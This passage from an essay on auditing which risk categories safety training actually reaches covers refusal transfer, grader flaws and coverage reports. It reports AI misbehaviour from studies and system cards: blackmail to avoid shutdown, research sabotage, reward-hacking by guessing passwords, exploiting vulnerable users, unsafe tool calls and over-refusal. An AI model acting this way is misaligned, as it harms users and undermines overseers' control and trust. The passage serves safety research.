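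They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two sources' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way. About 75,000 pairs chosen at random from the dataset were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data and the model would still learn the habit.

An auditor should therefore record which model wrote each answer and test whole sources as well as individual examples. Goodfire's largest reduction also came from removing sources, but the amount of data Goodfire removed makes that result harder to interpret.

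### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influence functions pick the wrong examples or whether deletion is too weak a test. In one experiment they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 7B by its influence on refusals. They then changed the 2.5% of examples that ranked highest and retrained. The safety scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, where a higher score is better and the unmodified model gets 79%, were:

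| Change | Highest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 78% | 76% |
| Double their weight | 78% | 79% |
| Replace their answers with refusals | 88% | 80% |
| Replace their answers with compliance | 33% | 35% |

Deleting the examples ranked as most responsible for teaching the model to refuse did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. Replacing their answers with refusals helped much more than replacing those of random examples, so the ranking was useful. On the same test, replacing answers with compliant ones did about equal damage for both groups. On another test, HarmBench, it lowered the score to 42% for the highest-ranked examples and 63% for random ones.

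The extra refusals had a price. The model's score on XSTest, which measures needless refusals, fell from 52% to 25%.

Deletion may have done so little because the model learned the same thing from similar prompts, as with the fake-invoice prompt. Rewriting avoids this problem because the model learns something new from the new answers. But it then shows what the model could learn from an example with a different answer, not what it learned from the original. Rewriting is therefore useful to a developer who wants to repair a model. An auditor who wants to know whether a prompt shaped the finished model still has to remove it, and should remove similar prompts along with it.

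### OpenAI's goblins

All these retraining experiments used fixed answers. Reinforcement learning creates a further problem for probes and judges, because they assess the text of an answer and ignore its advantage. An AI judge would therefore probably rate the 400 refusals of the forged-cheque prompt as excellent refusal training.

One remedy is to multiply each rollout's probe score by its advantage before adding the scores for the group. Eight refusals with equal rewards then give a total of zero, as they should. With one refusal and seven fraudulent emails, the total depends on how much the refusal's activations differ from those of the average email. Kowal and colleagues tested their scores only on supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor would need to check the weighted scores by retraining.

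Another approach is to start from the rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other settings combined.

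The company then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task matters because it rules out the possibility that some tasks simply earn higher rewards and also invite more metaphors. It is also the comparison that GRPO makes within a group, where even a slight preference for goblins could produce a strong push. (OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.)

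The 76.2% figure should be compared with about 50%, because a reward unrelated to creature words would still score the creature outputs higher in about half the datasets by chance. The figure also doesn't show how large the difference in scores was. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too, and the grader may have rewarded that playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in each answer and scoring it again would be a simple check.

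The habit spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. A developer who audited only the final fine-tuning data would have found the creatures but missed the reward that probably encouraged them.

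OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 used those words less once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used them even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. These results fit OpenAI's explanation, but the company doesn't report the decisive test, which would compare two training runs that differ only in that reward.

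Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a controlled test of a similar habit in DPO. The company added mentions of goblins to some of the answers in a preference dataset, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. Goodfire's method, which predicts what a model will learn before training starts, identified the planted habit from the data. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in what models learned. Changing the data or the training removed the goblin habit, but the same kinds of changes only partly fixed invented web links, a habit that came from a real dataset.

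A safety team could compare rewards in the same way, using safe and unsafe answers to the same fraud prompts instead of answers with and without goblins. If the grader tends to score the unsafe answers higher, training on those prompts will make the model more likely to help with fraud, even if the team meant to teach it to refuse.

If all the answers are fraudulent emails, as in most visits to the investment-scam prompt, the log has no refusal to compare them with. The team can write a few refusals and submit them to the grader, since it can score any text. If the refusals score well, the grader is sound and the policy didn't produce anything the grader could reward. If they score as badly as the emails, the model would have learned nothing even if it had happened to refuse during training, and the team has to fix the grader before trying larger groups or more visits.

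## Does a category that received no signal stay untrained?

If the model answers every fraud prompt in a run with fraud, the category never gives a training signal, but the finished model might still refuse scams. All categories share one set of weights, so an update that teaches the model to refuse hate speech can also change how it answers a request for a fake-charity email. Similarly, references to goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality that was rewarded for them. In recent experiments, refusal has spread easily from one topic to another, but much less reliably from ordinary chat to tool use.

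### From one topic to another

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, trained models to refuse one category of request and then tested them on others. The categories were crime, hate, sexual content, and unqualified health and legal advice. For each category, they first found the channels in the network that most affect whether an answer begins as a refusal. They then trained only those channels in two copies of the model, one to begin its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to begin them with agreement. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights.

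The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two of the edited models refused on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests. The columns for other categories show the lowest and highest of four results.

| Requests tested | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Edited for this category | Edited for other categories | Gemma-3-4B, original | Edited for this category | Edited for other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
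| Crime | 88 | 98 | 96–99 | 64 | 93 | 85–94 |
| Hate | 76 | 86 | 95–96 | 65 | 84 | 86–94 |
| Health | 50 | 80 | 80–90 | 10 | 50 | 50–70 |
| Legal | 65 | 100 | 95–100 | 30 | 75 | 55–95 |
| Sexual | 68 | 98 | 93–98 | 70 | 98 | 90–95 |

An edit for a different category usually worked about as well as an edit for the category itself. For hate, the edit for a different category worked better in every case, perhaps because the researchers chose the strength of each edit separately and the hate edit was weaker. The edited models refused only 1–11% of harmless prompts, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

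The smaller model still answered many of the health requests, whichever category the edit targeted. Kasliwal and colleagues think it represents this kind of harm poorly to begin with. (The health scores are all multiples of 10%, so the test probably contains only ten health requests, and the gap between 50% and 70% is two answers.)

This is good evidence that refusal can generalize to a category missing from the training prompts, but the method pushes the model directly towards written refusals, which GRPO doesn't do. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary training, which fine-tuned a model that had learned only to be helpful on data with whole safety categories removed. The model became safer on the missing categories too.

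Transfer also happens in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a run that rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health improved the model's scores on alignment tests outside health. Another run, with no health or science conversations, improved scores on health. The rewards covered beneficial behaviour in general, so these runs don't show how far the effects of a narrow reward for refusing would spread.

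Microsoft found that harm also spreads, since training on a single prompt can weaken a model's safety across many categories. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) concludes that the spread of misbehaviour has limits. It studies models that began to misbehave widely after fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour, and relates the misbehaviour to the distance between each test prompt and the training prompts in the model's activations. If refusal follows the same pattern, a risk category unlike anything else in the training set would gain the least from training on the others.

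Transfer can also restart a category's own training signal. If training on other crimes leads the model to occasionally refuse the investment scam prompt, some groups for that prompt will contain both refusals and compliant responses, and GRPO can begin to reinforce the refusals directly.

### What the categories share

Kasliwal and colleagues compared the channels they selected for different categories in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of channels on both divided by the number on at least one, and the average was 0.571. Two lists of equal length with this overlap share about 73% of their entries. Each list contained a fifth of the channels, so two random lists would share only about 20%.

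The rest of the network can learn to refuse too. As a check, the team edited the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked. Refusal of the targeted category was then 20 percentage points lower on average in Llama, but only about 4 points lower in Gemma.

The ability to write harmful answers is also partly shared across categories of harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000–80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had excluded malware requests that overlapped with the category being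 tested.

But part of each category's harm signal is specific to that category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* isolates that part in three models. The researchers calculated the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in general, and removed it from the direction for each of CatQA's eleven categories. They then added what remained to the activations for harmless requests. Adding the remainder for hate or adult content made all three models much more likely to judge the requests harmful. The remainder for fraud and deception had little effect, which suggests that these models recognise fraud mainly through the shared signal. Training on other categories might therefore carry over to fraud more easily than to hate.

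But recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the harmless requests. The models also differed more in which remainders caused refusals than in which caused judgements of harm, so an auditor can't assume that transfer measured in one model will hold in another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds a separate direction for each kind of refusal, with a common core.

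### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models show how a gap can survive extensive safety training. In a fictional test scenario, the model has access to a company's email and learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of such tests.

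The longer account, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three explanations:

- The safety training was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training to make the model more capable.
- The safety training had a gap, so in these situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

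Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible for the misconduct. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools, while the tests required the model to use tools. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its training on a smaller model, mainly with alignment data, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety rewards had encouraged misconduct, it should have risen.

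Two other results suggest that the model was reverting to behavior it learned earlier in training. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about some other AI. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't written for these tests and the later training stayed the same.

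The case against the second explanation is weaker because the runs focused on alignment data, so they could provide little evidence about whether training for other skills had made the model more willing to blackmail people.

The team then tried to correct the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

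| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looks least like the tests. The user faces the ethical dilemma, and the model only gives advice in a chat, but this data matched the results of 28 times as much data modelled on the tests. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

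The lack of tools in the old prompts can't be the whole problem. Scenarios very close to the tests barely helped when the answers only showed good behaviour, but chat data helped a great deal when the answers explained the reasons for it. The old answers probably also taught the model too little about why it should refuse.

A model can also score well on a test and still misbehave in situations unlike it. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on test-like scenarios.

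In a separate experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The users' harmful requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Even so, mixing these prompts with the originals made the model improve faster on the tests. The gain was small but statistically significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

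A record of gradients couldn't have exposed this gap, because prompts that aren't in the run have no rollouts, rewards or advantages. An auditor can see repeated visits to the investment-scam prompt and a mean reward near zero, but here every row in the log could have looked normal. Sorting the log by topic wouldn't have helped either, because the added tools didn't change the topics of the requests.

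Claude 4 had a similar gap. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would help users buy drugs and stolen identities if the system prompt told them to. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts, according to the model's system card, a public report on safety testing. The company doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several changes to fix the behaviour. But comparing the planned datasets with those the run actually loaded would have caught the mistake without analysing gradients.

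### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Other companies' models have similar trouble. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching versions of requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools. They checked the tool calls with fixed rules, such as whether the model had asked for protected patient data. The table covers harmful requests that each model had refused in chat:

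| Model | Unsafe tool call on the matching request |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 10% |

Command R's result looks better than it is. The model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

The versions for models with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts in both settings. It reports no violations in chat and violation rates of up to 85% with tools.

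Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available than in chat, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. A shared signal for harm therefore explains some of the failure, but the signal can be present in a model without affecting which action it takes.

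### How safe answers protect a model

A faulty reward may not affect a category later if the model already answers every prompt in it safely. GRPO learns only from sampled answers, so a grader that mistakenly scores harmful answers higher has no effect if the model never produces any.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tests this protection with deliberately faulty rewards. The researchers trained eleven chat models with GRPO, using simulated users' satisfaction as the reward. Half of the users were easy to exploit. For example, some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others wanted the model to share their political views.

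As life coaches, larger chat models learned to exploit these users much less than smaller ones did. To find out whether size or safety training protected against this, the team repeated the experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models that had no safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, so the protection came from the earlier safety training.

It didn't work in the other two settings, where the model gave general advice or discussed politics. There, larger models became more exploitative. In the advice setting, telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models may be better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at noticing which users want approval.

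The researchers also could not tell from the first answers which models would resist. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated both kinds of user alike. The 4-billion-parameter model continued to do so for half the run, then changed sharply and ended up more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family.

Rare harmful answers could explain such a delay. Each run sampled about 1,500 answers to users who were easy to exploit. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times has a 78% chance of giving at least one in a sample that size, and GRPO could then reinforce it strongly. A check of 100 answers before training would miss a problem that rare about 90% of the time. The protection also disappears if developers train on answers the model didn't write, because these can include harmful answers no matter how unlikely the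 model was to produce them.

### When a lack of signal is harmless

A lack of signal in a category does little harm if the model already answers safely wherever people will use it. Chen and colleagues call the all-safe case saturation, meaning there is little left to learn. To confirm this for the forged-cheque prompt, a developer would need to test new requests, including some where the model has tools or an unusual system prompt. The developer should also repeat the test after any later training that might weaken refusals or reward harmful answers.

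If the groups were all unsafe, the developer should test the finished model before assuming that it learned nothing, because training on other categories may have taught it to refuse fraud too. If it still helps with scams, that training did not make up for the missing signal, and the category needs another remedy, such as supervised training on written refusals. If the prompts were never in the run, testing the finished model is the only way to find out how it responds to them, because the log contains no data on them.

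Even when the finished model refuses fraud, it matters which training prompts its refusals depend on. If they depend on prompts about hate speech and other crimes, a developer who cuts those prompts from the next run could weaken the model's refusal of fraud without changing any fraud prompts.

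## How would a report show which risk categories were skipped?

A coverage report is a table with one row for each risk category. Each row gives the amount of training signal the category's prompts produced and shows how safely the finished model answers requests of that kind. Developers who keep a record of every prompt already have most of the data. But a category with no data still needs a row, and a good test result is easy to mistake for evidence of training.

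### Building the table

Developers should settle the list of categories before training starts. If they drew it up afterwards, they could hide a category that gave no signal by merging it with a busier one. The list also needs a version number, because categories change. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic added a category for illegal substances to its safety tests, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child-safety tests into one. After a change like that, developers have to relabel the old prompts before they can compare two runs.

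Next they label every prompt they plan to use, including those that a filter may later remove, and join the labels to the training log. The program that does this should start from the list of categories and look up the log entries for each one, writing a zero where it finds none. If it groups the log by label instead, a category that never entered the run gets no row. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) applies the same principle to audits of finished AI systems. It lists several ways in which a model can leak private data, and any without a test stays in the audit as an empty slot.

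It also helps to count how many prompts in each category the developers planned to use, loaded, kept after filtering, visited and used in an update. If most of a category's prompts disappear, the counts show at which stage.

The last step is a test on new requests, which should come from a different source than the training prompts because the model may do well only on familiar wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a good way to do this for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). Half of the test prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data.

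Developers should run the same test on the model from before the training run, since it may already have scored high. They should also test without the instructions and filters they add to the finished product. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responds appropriately in 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, and in 94% with it. The 94% figure matters more to users of that service, but the 60% figure is better evidence of what training did.

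### Five states

A category can be in one of five states, which call for different responses. To tell which state a category is in, developers need safe-or-unsafe labels that don't come from the grader.

A category with no visits is absent. It is uniformly safe if nearly all of its groups contain only safe answers, and uniformly unsafe if nearly all contain only unsafe ones (95% would be a reasonable cut-off for both). For any other category, we can take each group that contains both kinds, pair every safe answer with every unsafe one, and count how often the safe answer got the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. A group with three safe and five unsafe answers gives 15 pairs. If the safe answer wins nearly every time, the category is active. If it wins about half the time, the answers are indistinguishable to the grader. A figure well below half means that unsafe answers tend to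 get higher rewards than safe ones, and the team should stop the run.

If the model always refuses some prompts in a category and always helps with the rest, the category fits none of these states, and developers should split it into two rows.

Here is an invented run with 10,000 visits, groups of eight and a reward of 0 or 1. The signal column uses summed absolute advantages, and the last column gives the share of safe answers to new requests before and after the run.

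| Category | State | Visits | Mean reward | All safe | Mixed | All unsafe | Share of signal | Safe on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Active | 4,000 | 0.62 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 96.7% | 41% → 93% |
| Weapons | Uniformly safe | 3,000 | 1.00 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.8% | 99% → 99% |
| Fraud | Uniformly unsafe | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.9% | 1% → 3% |
| Self-harm | Indistinguishable to the grader | 2,000 | 1.00 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.6% | 66% → 68% |
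| Stalking | Absent | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0% | 55% → 74% |

The hate speech prompts are working, and the developers should keep them. They might still look at the 10% of groups that were all unsafe, in case those come from one kind of request.

Prompts about weapons accounted for 30% of the visits but produced under 2% of the signal. Since the model also does well on new requests, the developers can keep a few of these prompts as a safeguard and use the rest of the visits elsewhere, preferably on harder requests about weapons.

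Sampling fraud prompts more often during reinforcement learning would do little to increase refusals, because the model almost never refuses them. It first needs supervised training on written refusals, and then perhaps another round of reinforcement learning.

Self-harm prompts have the same mean reward as weapons prompts, so a report based only on rewards would count both categories as successes. Perhaps the grader passes any answer that includes a helpline number, even if the rest is harmful. The developers have to fix the grader and test it on the saved answers before they train on these prompts again.

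The team should find the stage at which the stalking prompts disappeared. The model still improved on stalking requests, presumably because training on other categories taught it to refuse these too, but it fails on a quarter of new ones.

With a learned reward model, amplified noise could give the self-harm row a large share of the signal. But the model would still prefer the safe answer to the unsafe one only about half the time, which would reveal the problem.

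A reward that mixes several goals can also put signal in the log that has nothing to do with safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Eight severe violations all get a reward of 0, but eight perfectly safe answers get different rewards if they differ in helpfulness. Mild violations could even push the model the wrong way. Two slightly harmful answers with a safety score of 0.2 and helpfulness scores of 0.5 and 0.9 get rewards of 0.10 and 0.18, which favours the more helpful one. Developers should therefore report the signal from groups with both safe and unsafe answers separately from the rest.

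### What an average hides

Suppose fraud makes up 1% of the prompts in a run, every response in every fraud group is unsafe, and the other prompts have a mean reward of 0.90. The run-wide mean is then 0.891, compared with 0.900 if the model refused fraud as reliably as everything else. That difference is too small to notice on a reward curve.

An overall test score can also hide a skipped category. If 1% of the test prompts concern fraud, a model that helps with every one of them loses at most one percentage point. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% overall for harmless responses to harmful requests, with a margin of 0.73 points either way, according to Anthropic's card. Complete failure in a category that small would lower the score by at most slightly more than the margin.

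In a real example from the card, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5, and according to Anthropic most of that gap comes from illegal substances, one of 16 policy areas in the test. If the areas had equal weight, Fable 5.1's score in that area must have been at least 13 points lower. Many of the failures were mild. The model tended to refuse the request itself and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict. Anthropic added the illegal substances category with Mythos Preview, so under the older list the largest regression in the test would have had no row of its own.

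Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a risk by its worst result because an average can hide it. Their example uses published figures for how often an early version of GPT-4 disclosed an email address that someone had put into its context. The rate was 0% with no encouragement, 51% after one example of a disclosure and 84% after three. The 45% average hides the fact that the model is safe against the simplest attack but has almost no protection against a slightly better one. They give it the lowest grade and add a flag to show that the problem extends beyond one test. A coverage report should likewise list its worst results first.

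### How much a clean row proves

Suppose developers test the finished model on 200 fraud prompts, sample eight answers to each and find no unsafe answer among the 1,600. The true rate of unsafe answers could still be above zero. The usual upper bound, u, is the rate at which a sample of n independent answers would have only a 5% chance of being this clean:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

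For n = 1,600, the bound is about 0.2%, but this holds only if the eight answers to each prompt are independent tests. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, a second answer to the same prompt adds no information. The sample size is then effectively 200, the number of prompts, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

The truth usually lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

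effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same prompt are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.3, the 1,600 answers count as about 516 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.6%. Developers can't estimate ρ from a sample without failures, because all its answers have the same label, but they can estimate it from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. If they haven't done so, 1.5% is the figure to report.

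The bound also depends on whether prompts are related. Anthropic's new test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model handled all 160 conversations well, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% treating every conversation as independent, or 17% counting only the scenarios. The 17% figure is pessimistic because conversations from the same scenario do differ, but 16 scenarios are few for a claim about a whole category.

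The more rows a report has, the more likely it is that at least one bound is too low. With 16 categories of 200 prompts each, developers who want 95% confidence in all the bounds at once have to raise each from 1.5% to about 2.8%.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the prompts are unlike what users send. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but it can't bound how often users get unsafe answers. The sample should also come from the finished model, because the answers in the training log came from a model that was still changing.

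### Broad labels and prompts with several labels

A broad category can hide a gap just as a run-wide average does. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI tested models on about 9,000 prompts in four categories: illicit behaviour (including biological threats and cybersecurity), erotic content, hate and sensitive information. Compared with otherwise identical models given refusal training, models trained with OpenAI's new method gave safer answers to illicit prompts with unclear intent but slightly less safe answers to openly malicious ones. A single figure for the illicit category would have hidden this difference.

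Narrower categories have fewer prompts, so their bounds are looser. If developers divided 9,000 prompts evenly among the 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's test, each combination of area and language would have about 80. Even with no unsafe answers, the upper bound on the unsafe-answer rate for a single combination would be 3.7%, counting each prompt once.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk in two if it needs two different test methods, and merge two risks that auditors would always test together. A similar rule for training data would be to split a category whenever the grader applies different standards to different parts of it. A refusal is a good answer to someone who wants a forged cheque but a poor one to someone in distress, so those prompts need separate rows.

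Developers should label each prompt by topic, whether the model has tools, what kind of system prompt it has, the language, and whether the request comes in one message or builds up over a conversation. Topic labels alone aren't enough, as Anthropic's missing tool-use prompts showed. Developers don't need a row for every combination of labels, but they should check that every important combination has prompts.

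Many prompts belong to more than one category. An email from a fake charity that collects bank details, for example, is both fraud and a privacy violation. If developers count each prompt only under its main label, the shares add up to 100%, but some categories look emptier than they are. If they count it under every label that applies, the shares add up to more than 100%, and a category can be credited with training signal from prompts that are mainly about something else.

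For example, suppose 200 prompts have a privacy label, and 180 of them are also labelled as hate speech because they combine abuse with a request for help exposing someone's address. If the model learns to refuse all 180 because of the abuse, the privacy row looks active, even though the model may have given only unsafe answers to the 20 prompts that concern only privacy. The report would show this if it counted every label and gave each category a separate line for prompts with no other label.

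### Finding categories that nobody listed

A category missing from the list itself is the hardest gap to find. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a table of their own categories can't reveal it, because the missing category has no row. They therefore took someone else's complete list and checked whether their taxonomy covered each entry. They chose the 12 risk areas in AI 600-1, a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because the list is short, recent and independent of their work.

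Seven of the 12 areas had a direct match in the taxonomy and four had a partial one. Intellectual property had neither, because the taxonomy covers leaks of confidential information, which overlap with it, but not copyright or patents. This gap was named, rather than filled by stretching a category to fit, so that users know to look elsewhere.

A safety-training team can repeat this check in an afternoon. Some of NIST's areas, such as environmental impact, don't apply because no prompt could train a model to avoid them. For each of the others, the team should name the matching row, note a partial match, or report a gap.

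The outside list also has gaps. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with NIST's 2024 list and found no counterpart to their category for AI agents. A team could cover all 12 areas on NIST's list and still have no prompts in which the model acts with tools. It is safer to use several lists, including at least one written for agents.

Developers can also check the list of risk categories against real use. They could label a random sample of harmful user requests by category, with "none of these" as an option. If 40 out of 500 requests get that label, the list misses about 8% of the harmful requests users send, and reading those 40 will probably suggest the missing category.

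### What developers publish

Developers publish a good deal about how models behave in each risk category and very little about how training treated it.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with separate sections on child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections. Its training section covers everything after pretraining in one sentence, which describes the aim of producing an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) titles his notes on the opening part of the new card "The Usual Model Training Summary", which suggests that this part hasn't grown much.

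OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is similar. It reports safety tests by category, including six for users under 18, such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. According to the card, OpenAI also built new protections for teenagers into the later stages of training. This indicates that the company trained for those risks, but the card doesn't report how many prompts it used or whether those prompts drew answers with different rewards. Its general account of training describes reinforcement learning in a few sentences, without figures.

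Publishing the missing figures for each category might not take OpenAI much extra work. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, its training method already assigns every safety prompt a category, which determines the rules the grader applies. The company would only have to count the prompts in its training record by category.

Developers that release their models' weights tend to explain more. NVIDIA describes how it filtered the prompts for Nemotron 3 Super, and the Qwen team gives the number of training samples left after it dropped those with uniform answers. That number is a rough count of the prompts that could give a signal. Giving this count for each risk category, before and after filtering, would already make a simple coverage report.

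Without training figures, it is hard to interpret changes between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, acknowledged regressions on suicide and self-harm and room for improvement on child safety, which the company planned to address in later training. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the share of appropriate responses in long conversations rose from 54% to 60% for self-harm and fell from 89% to 84% for child safety, both within the margins of error. New prompts may have given no signal, or a signal that didn't carry over to the test, or Anthropic may not have added any yet. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and we can't tell from test scores which one is right.

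Anthropic does publish some statistics about cheating during the training run. It used another model to look for episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers from outside the task, and to judge whether the attempt earned a reward. On one set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 made such attempts in at least 20% of episodes. On a large family of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of episodes. We can't divide one figure by the other because they come from different sets of tasks. For fraud or self-harm, a coverage report would likewise need to show how often the behaviour occurred and how often training rewarded it.

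The same part of the card shows why such records are worth keeping. Early in the run, people reading the model's attempts at computer tasks noticed that some tasks favored destructive actions. In one kind, the model faced a login screen but hadn't been given a password, so it earned rewards by guessing one. Anthropic then checked every task of this type, found that about half encouraged cheating or made it easy, and removed those from future runs.

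### What the law requires

Anthropic's compliance framework covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, neither of which requires anything like a coverage report.

The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to document the main stages and methods of training, what they designed the model to optimise for, and where the data came from and how they selected it. Regulators can request this documentation, but most of it doesn't have to be public. Developers of the most capable models also send the EU's AI Office a risk report that must describe the training method, training data and test results. These developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have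 to assess fraud and self-harm only if they identify them as systemic risks. A developer could therefore comply fully without ever calculating how often the answers to its fraud prompts earned different rewards.

A California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including the types of labels in them. Readers could learn from this summary that a dataset has a fraud label, which is evidence of what the developer collected or, at most, used.

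### Objections to publishing

The best argument for disclosure is that a coverage report can reveal a problem nobody has thought to test for. If a row is uniformly unsafe or absent, people outside the company know where to look, and customers know where they need their own safeguards. The report would also let people check statements such as "we trained the model to refuse fraud."

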